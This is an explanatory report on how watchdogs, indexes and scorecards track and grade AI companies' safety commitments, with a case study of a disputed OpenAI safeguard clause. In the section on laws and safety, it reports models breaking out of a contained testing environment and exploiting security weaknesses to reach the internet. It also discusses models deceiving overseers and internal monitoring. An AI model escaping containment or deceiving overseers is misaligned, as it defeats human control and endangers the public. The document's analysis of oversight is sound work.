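# Tracking and scoring changes to AI companies' safety commitments: methods, errors and effects

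## What do AI companies promise about safety, and who keeps score?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published a growing number of safety promises. They say they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft and, in some cases, hold a model back if the safeguards it needs are not ready. Many of these are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law required. Nonprofit groups, academics and journalists monitor these promises. Some keep trackers, which are public records of what a company promised, how the text changed and whether the company complied. Others publish scorecards, which turn evidence about companies into grades or percentages. Both give readers a verdict, such as "fulfilled", "weakened" or "C+".

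Readers can understand such a verdict only if they know which promise the scorer assessed. Companies have made promises to governments and written their own safety policies, and several laws now require the largest companies to have such a policy and follow it.

### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration. EPIC, an American privacy group, lists the companies in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it.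 They also promised to reward people who report vulnerabilities, to mark AI-generated audio and images, to publish a report on each significant new model, to prioritize research on societal risks, and to build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

It is easy to check whether a company published a report on its new model, but much harder to tell from outside whether it gave "priority" to a field of research. The text also has a scope clause. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a scorer must first decide whether a model is covered. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023. The White House's fact sheet for that round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional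 Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes the pledges in plain language but omits the scope clause, so anyone who scores from it will hold companies to a broader promise than the one in the July text.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more specific promises under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each would publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. But the companies themselves assess whether the remaining risk is low enough. Their approaches "may evolve", provided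 they explain the changes publicly, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025.

AI companies still make pledges of this kind. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

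### The companies' own frameworks

The first safety frameworks appeared in September 2023, before the Seoul pledge. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could offer. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and must have appropriate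 security controls while developing it. The next level, "Critical", covers, for instance, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

In practice, the company tests the model, compares the results with the wording of the threshold, and puts the matching safeguards in place if the model has crossed it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop developing or releasing models until they are, a promise known as a pause commitment. Nearly every important word in the rule ("meaningful", "basic", "sufficiently") calls for judgment by the company.

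METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025 and looked for nine elements in each. All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would test in a way meant to bring out a model's full abilities. A threshold is of little use if the test underestimates what the model can do.

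These counts show only whether a policy includes a clause, so a vague clause counts the same as a strict one. They are also out of date. METR worked from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay on the work of the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, Anthropic dropped its core commitment to pause in February 2026.

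### Laws that require a framework

California was the first state to make the framework a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer is one whose annual revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The duty to comply is new, and a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, where in 2024 it risked embarrassment.

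The law does not say where the thresholds should lie. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, says in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Gallagher argues that the law leaves both the substance and the checking to the companies. The Carnegie report is partly in agreement, since it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, verification of companies' claims is less developed than the reliance on companies.

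New York has followed with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment also cut the penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a company $1 million and a later one $3 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

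In Europe, the duty is set out in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code is somewhat more specific about content. A passage that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

Scoring is harder because the framework a company files under the law may not be the one it is known for. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

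A dispute over OpenAI's two documents began within months. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini report that the company's documentation for three releases between June and September 2026, the last of them GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers, and that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed Astra under that framework and given it the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. On this evidence, OpenAI applied one document and published no sign of having applied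 the other, so the verdict "OpenAI followed its framework" could be right or wrong depending on which document the scorer checked.

### The scorekeepers

The people who keep score differ most in what they look at.

The Midas Project runs two of the trackers. Its Watchtower records changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, with a written analysis of each case. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker grades companies on whether they fulfilled a single pledge. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results days after the February deadline, reporting that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-.

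SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the quality of companies' risk management, based largely on their frameworks. A company can lose points in these ratings for having a weak policy, even if it has followed that policy fully.

Two scorecards cover a company's conduct as a whole. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and has six domains containing 37 indicators, which are individual questions or criteria for judging a company. Seven outside experts do the grading. AI Lab Watch, a solo project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, rated companies on what they had done to make their systems safer.

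The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a team led by Stanford researchers, measures how much a company discloses to the public about how it builds its models and how people use them. A company can score well even if what it discloses is unflattering.

METR gives no grades. *Common Elements* quotes the frameworks side by side, and METR warns on its index page, *Published company policies*, that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance.

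| Scorekeeper | What a good result means | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Watchtower | The Midas Project has recorded no weakening or violation | Active; the Midas Project published new findings in September 2026 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The company published what it pledged in Seoul | The announced grades describe February 2025 |
| SaferAI ratings | The company describes sound risk management | Revised at least into 2025 |
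| AI Safety Index | Expert reviewers think well of the company's conduct | Active; latest edition July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | One researcher thought well of the company's conduct | Appears idle since 2025 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The company discloses a lot | Third edition December 2025 |
| Common Elements | No result; description only | Last updated December 2025 |

### Four different questions

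Scores of AI companies' safety commitments can answer four different questions: whether the document is good, whether it has stayed the same, whether the company follows it, and whether the company is safe. Much of the confusion about these verdicts comes from mistaking a score on one question for a score on another.

In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, some companies rank above others that have better policy documents. The Future of Life Institute lists xAI among the companies that published fuller frameworks, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai both finished above it, though neither has published a framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

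Whether a company has changed its safety framework is a poor guide to the framework's quality. Google DeepMind revised its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The institute counts this as progress, but it also lists Google DeepMind among the companies that have weakened their pause commitments. A tracker that recorded only "changed" would not distinguish the improvements from the weakening, and it would show nothing against a company that published a vague framework and never revised it.

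Following a safety framework doesn't show that the framework is demanding. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework would probably answer yes, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. That is a critic's reading of Anthropic's motives, but any company that writes its own rules could make them easy to follow.

Complying with a safety law does not guarantee safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards that as a mistake. Legislators had anticipated the general problem, writing in the findings of *California SB 53*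 (California Legislature, 2025) that the act was meant to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care". In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

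Anthropic's record shows how much assessments of a single company can differ. Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and leads in five of the six domains. The Midas Project's Watchtower, however, has a full analysis of how Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute does not dispute that finding, and its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change.

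## How does a tracker turn documents into a grade?

To grade a company, a scorer decides what to look for, how well the company does on each point and how much each point counts. Scorers use much the same safety frameworks, research papers, news stories and system cards (the reports companies publish on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). But they make their decisions at different stages and publish different amounts of their reasoning. These differences affect which company ranks highest and how much of the grade an outsider can check.

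### Seven reviewers and two averages

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains. Information Sharing has ten, Current Harms nine and Risk Assessment six. Safety Frameworks, Governance and Accountability, and Existential Safety have four each. Existential Safety covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026. They also sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. They put the evidence and answers into grading sheets, which explain what each indicator covers, why it matters and what the staff found about each company. The sheets also summarize Chinese regulation and the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice and American state laws. Reviewers may use these rules as a reference point, but the institute does not ask them to grade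 by legal compliance.

The seven reviewers then read the sheets. Each grades only the domains that match their expertise, so a grade may come from fewer than seven people. A reviewer gives each company one letter for the whole domain, based on an absolute standard rather than a comparison with its competitors. The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the four Safety Frameworks indicators as equal while another gives a D to any company without independent oversight, whatever else its framework contains.

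The institute converts each letter to its value on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ through 2.0 for a C to 0 for an F. If three reviewers give a company a B, a C and a D for its framework, the domain score is (3.0 + 2.0 + 1.0) / 3 = 2.0, a C. The institute then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Both averages have side effects. Three reviewers who all chose a C would also have produced a 2.0, and since the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, an outsider can't tell whether the reviewers agreed. Averaging the domains also weights indicators unevenly, because each domain counts for a sixth of the total however many indicators it has. If reviewers treated all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks would carry about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%.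 One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Counting this less than how a company governs risk is probably sensible, but the exact ratio depends on how the institute grouped its indicators.

The institute publishes the evidence, the averaged grades and some of the reviewers' comments. How the reviewers got from the evidence to their grades is harder to reconstruct. For example, nobody outside the panel can tell how much Anthropic's retreat on pausing lowered its Safety Frameworks grade, which was a B-.

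### 780 small judgments

SaferAI's researchers split the grading into much smaller judgments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 judgments. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each judgment, the researchers published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The explanations run to more than 100,000 words.

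One criterion is whether the company defines its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A scorer looks for a clear statement covering each area of risk, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that does not mention risk tolerance gets 0%, and one that barely acknowledges it gets 10%. Partial treatment gets 25% and moderate treatment gets 50%, and the scores above that are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider").

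Stelling and colleagues then combine the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The benchmark is deliberately aspirational. A score of 18% does not mean that a company keeps 18% of its promises or does 18% of what safety requires, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural in a field this young. To show what is already feasible, they took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had reached on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. A company that adopted all the best existing practices would score 54%, three times the median.

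The composite reaches 54%, which makes it harder for a company to object that scores up to that level are impossible. In governance, the composite reaches 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers. In risk analysis and evaluation, the composite reaches only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do this well. But the composite assumes that a single company could adopt everything at once, which a small developer might not be able to afford.

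Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks, so even with its extra detail, their study does not test conduct. It may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less. They also check whether a provision is present without judging its quality, so a company could score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. Like METR, they used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% applies to a version that is no longer in force.

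### One author's weights, and verdicts in words

Stein-Perlman (2025) produced AI Lab Watch's grades himself, without a panel. He listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, grouped these criteria into categories, set their weights and scored the companies from public information. He gave a criterion more weight if it mattered more for safety at the time and if it provided more signal, so an important practice that outsiders can barely observe might count for little. He called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. Its descriptions of what companies did remain useful as history, but its weights reflect what one person thought important in 2025.

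The Seoul Commitment Tracker had a narrower scope. The Midas Project divided the Seoul pledge into five components, assessed each signatory's progress on them, and published the results as letter grades. Even the six companies that had publicly fulfilled every component got no more than a B-. The grades seem to reflect quality as well as fulfillment, since the Midas Project criticized vague and incomplete risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company with a B- may therefore have done everything it pledged, but done some of it badly.

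Verdicts in words can separate fulfillment from quality more clearly than numerical scores. *AI Elections Accord Evaluations* (2025), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, covers a pledge that technology companies made in 2024 to counter deceptive AI in elections. The evaluators chose between "commitment met", "partially met" and "commitment not met", and gave a reason. One company got "partially met" because it had not mentioned direct engagement with civil society or subject experts, a verdict that readers can understand and the company can dispute.

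A three-category scale is crude because "partially met" could describe a company that missed a single detail or one that did almost nothing else right. The labels can also suggest more checking than took place. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' written claims as truthful and did not verify them with outside information, so "met" means that a company's own account was satisfactory.

### What happens when one domain is left out

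xAI owes its seventh place in the Summer 2026 index, behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, largely to Current Harms, the domain that covers safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, past incidents and military use. The Future of Life Institute says the domain is about demonstrated outcomes "rather than commitments or processes". A reader who mainly wants to know about commitments could reasonably leave it out.

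| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Current Harms | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Information Sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Average of the letters, all six domains | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
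| Average of the letters without Current Harms | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Published overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Without Current Harms, xAI averages 0.54, Alibaba Cloud 0.48 and Z.ai 0.34. xAI rises from seventh place to fifth, although the evidence and the reviewers' scores are unchanged.

This calculation uses grades that the institute has rounded down. For example, xAI's overall score of 0.65 appears as an F, although it is just short of a D-. An F in one domain can therefore stand for anything from 0 to almost 0.7, which is why the averages in the table are lower than the published scores. The published scores are consistent with averages in the other five domains of roughly 0.64 to 0.78 for xAI, 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. xAI may well have the highest average of the three, but the ranges overlap too much to be sure. Most of the 0.2-point gap between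 xAI and the other two, and perhaps all of it, comes from a single domain.

The top of SaferAI's ranking also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI has the higher average across the other three dimensions, 33% to 29%.

Some results don't depend on how the domains are weighted. In the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a better grade than all six other companies in every one of the six domains, so no choice of weights could move Meta or any other company into the top three. A reader can check any ranking for this by looking at the table. If one company is ahead of another in every domain, no weighting can reverse their order.

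### Why trends are hard to read

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year and prints an arrow next to any company whose grade has changed. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI got a downward arrow because its grade fell from C+ to C. Its overall score fell by 0.03, from 2.31 in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither company got an arrow because neither crossed a grade boundary.

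Three small changes in reviewers' grades could account for OpenAI's 0.03 decline. If five reviewers graded each domain and one of them lowered a company from C+ to C in one domain, the domain score would drop by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01.

The panel and the questions also changed between the two editions. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, joined as a reviewer. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without his. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two to Current Harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. A company that behaved as it had six months earlier could get a lower grade because the institute now asks about its defense contracts. xAI did not return the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so the reviewers had less information from the company.

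xAI's overall score fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek's from 1.02 to 0.47. The Current Harms grade would have to fall by about three full letters, for instance from a B to an F, to lower the overall score by half a point on its own. The two new indicators are therefore unlikely to fully explain these larger declines.

An unchanged overall grade can also hide changes in a company's commitments and in its grades for individual areas. Anthropic received a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), and again the following winter (2.67) and in Summer 2026 (2.66). Between the last two editions, it dropped its pause commitment and its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+. Higher marks in other areas must have made up for most of that.

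SaferAI keeps its method fixed so that its ratings can be compared over time, but it has done so only since its latest redesign. Its first ratings, in 2024, covered system cards and published research as well as frameworks. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly because companies publish very different amounts and the old approach could favor larger ones. That is a good reason, but it means a company's 2024 rating can't be compared with its current one.

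A tracker's text can also contradict its grade table by mistake. The text of the Summer 2026 index says of Existential Safety that "No company exceeds C-", which implies that at least one company got a C-. But the highest grade in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. A journalist who relied on the text would report a higher grade than the table shows.

### How far do graders agree?

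A tracker can check its grades by having two people score the same documents without seeing each other's marks, then publishing how often they agree. AI Lab Watch had a single scorer. The Future of Life Institute has several reviewers but does not publish their individual grades.

At SaferAI, one researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Stelling and colleagues write that they "iterated until disagreements were minimal". This will have caught mistakes, but they give no figure for the size of the initial disagreements. A reviewer who has already seen a colleague's score is also a weaker check than one who hasn't. The researchers acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp, and that reasonable people might disagree about a given passage.

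A few such disagreements could change the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the gap before rounding is about three-quarters of a point. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so two such changes in Google DeepMind's favor would erase Meta's lead.

Other scorers rank these two companies in the opposite order. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorecard covers. They looked only at frameworks, where Meta describes possible threats in more detail and Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases. The other scorecards also give credit for safety research and system cards. Stelling and colleagues consider the assessments complementary.

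That is probably most of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks separately, using indicators that SaferAI developed, and Google DeepMind (C) still scores higher than Meta (C-). The frameworks may have changed between the two assessments, or different people may have read similar text differently.

Disagreement between raters has a longer record in finance. ESG ratings grade companies on their environmental, social and governance performance, and investors use them to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six major rating agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The paper sorted the agencies' indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into three parts. Measurement,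 or how agencies assess the same thing, accounted for 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge labor practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Scope, the choice of what to include, accounted for 38%, and weight, how much each category counts, accounted for 6%.

These proportions may not hold for AI, where scorers rate a dozen companies rather than thousands. If they do, critics who argue about weights are focusing on the smallest problem. It would matter far more whether two people who read the same paragraph of a framework gave it the same score, and AI scorecards don't report that. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency's general opinion of a company influenced its scores in specific categories. A reviewer who gives one letter grade to a whole domain, with no fixed weights, could easily let their opinion of the company influence the grade without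 noticing.

### Is a rough number better than none?

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the redesigned AI Lab Watch in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, where he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a commenter, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and better than any existing substitute, and that a more conservative design would fail to convey a lot of real information. Habryka, who had worked on the site's design, added that without scores readers would face a huge amount of prose, whereas a table shows them where companies differ most and which entries are worth opening.

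This is a good defense of numbers as an index to the text, but a weaker one of the overall percentage, which people quote but readers can't use to find any particular entry. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, thought it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

In SaferAI's study, a score of 50% on a single criterion means that the framework addresses the point moderately well but leaves important gaps. The study includes the relevant quotation, so readers who disagree with the score can check it. An overall score can only be interpreted by comparison. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is nearly twice the median but well below the 54% that a company could reach by copying its competitors.

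## Should a promise be judged by its words or by its purpose?

Two people can agree on what a company did and still disagree about whether it kept a promise, because one reads the promise literally and the other reads it purposively. On a literal reading, a company complies if it does what the words say, while on a purposive reading it must achieve what the promise was for. A company that promises to test every model before release, and then tests one for ten minutes, complies on the literal reading but not on the purposive one.

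### Four rules, and where each goes wrong

A literal reading is the easiest to check, since the scorer and the company are looking at the same text. It fails when the text is vague, or when a danger can grow without meeting the stated conditions. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it will halt development if a model reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. One sign of this is that the model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that OpenAI defines neither the improvement nor the number of months, and estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before this sign appeared. OpenAI also lists an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent, but a scorer who relied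 only on the speed criterion would record no breach while that progress accumulated.

Judging a promise by its purpose avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what the purpose was. A company can choose a convenient one after the event, while a critic can choose one that is hard to meet. If the purpose is defined only as "safety", any release that a scorer considers unsafe counts as a broken promise, and the scorer is then judging the release instead of the promise.

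Courts have the same trouble with contracts, and one of their rules is useful here, although a voluntary commitment is not a contract. The rule counts unclear wording against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clear and shouldn't profit from having been vague. Courts usually turn to this rule only after other ways of settling the meaning have failed, and scorers have good reason to do the same. Frameworks leave so much to judgment that a scorer who always chose the strictest meaning could find any company in breach. The rule also falls hardest on companies that write detailed promises, because a company that promises nothing specific gives critics nothing to interpret.

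The other rule is based on reliance. Courts sometimes enforce a promise that isn't a formal contract if others reasonably acted on it. Applying this rule to a safety commitment means asking what the company led readers to believe. Evidence of their beliefs from before the dispute is hard to find, and later recollections are unreliable because people tend to remember having been more certain than they were. A strict version of the rule would also favor companies with bad reputations, since it wouldn't hold a company to promises that nobody trusted enough to rely on.

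### OpenAI's clause on misaligned models

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code and the first that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI says that at this level it will "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it. The clause covers OpenAI's use of the model inside the company, so a scorer who checks only the public release can't tell whether OpenAI complied.

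The condition that OpenAI later relied on appears in the column about harm but not in the safeguards column. There, OpenAI says that a model able to bypass its technical restrictions could compromise the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

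OpenAI raised the problem itself in a note late in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of such a model needed the safeguards. It said it had meant that they were needed when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but also that it had no robust tests for it and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public benchmark.

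OpenAI had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing actions after they happened. It conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. The argument was therefore mostly about whether OpenAI had been required to have adequate safeguards.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, a law that five weeks earlier had made it illegal for a company to ignore its own safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified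 it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous rather than admitting it hadn't followed its plan.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on the substitute tests. The spokesperson added that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework.

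The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune's follow-up in July reported no enforcement action. In November 2026 the attorney general sued over a closely related matter, but the filing does not settle what this clause means.

### Where the verdicts part

A literal reading of the clause counts against OpenAI. The safeguards column contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, which OpenAI did not deny having met. The framework does not define "large-scale", but OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of its coding models through standard tools, and it said in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones.

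OpenAI also has a textual argument, because the framework says elsewhere that safeguards must minimize the "associated risk", and the risk in the neighboring column requires autonomy. But an appendix weakens this argument by listing a lack of autonomous capability as one of five claims that could show OpenAI has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. If a lack of autonomy meant that the requirement did not apply, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of satisfying the requirement. On this reading, OpenAI could still have complied by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex wasn't autonomous. The appendix suggests using evaluations of long-range autonomy to show this, but OpenAI said it did not have robust ones.

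The critics overstated their case when they said the wording was perfectly clear. Months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch had published a close reading of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It said the misalignment safeguards "probably" applied to models with High cyber capability, but a footnote added that "it's not clear" and that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The same post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so its author was unlikely to be making excuses for the company, and the ambiguity was probably real.

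Judging the promise by its purpose supports only part of OpenAI's position. OpenAI describes harm from a model that can both hack its way past restrictions and keep going for long periods without help. If a model can't do the second, the safeguards have less to protect against, so it makes sense to treat autonomy as a condition for requiring them. But if the safeguards depend on autonomy, OpenAI must also find out whether the model has it, and be careful if it can't tell, to serve the promise's purpose.

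OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold for cyber capability, but applied the rating anyway because it could not rule the possibility out. For autonomy, however, it treated a lack of evidence as enough to rule the capability out. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the cyber decision and argued that the same logic, applied to autonomy, required the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing.

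The evidence on autonomy in the system card is mixed. Government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security lab Irregular gave it. The definitions are a bigger problem for OpenAI than the test results. A model can reach High cyber capability by automating attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without direction. It is hard to see how OpenAI could confidently rule out long-range autonomy when it cannot rule out High cyber capability.

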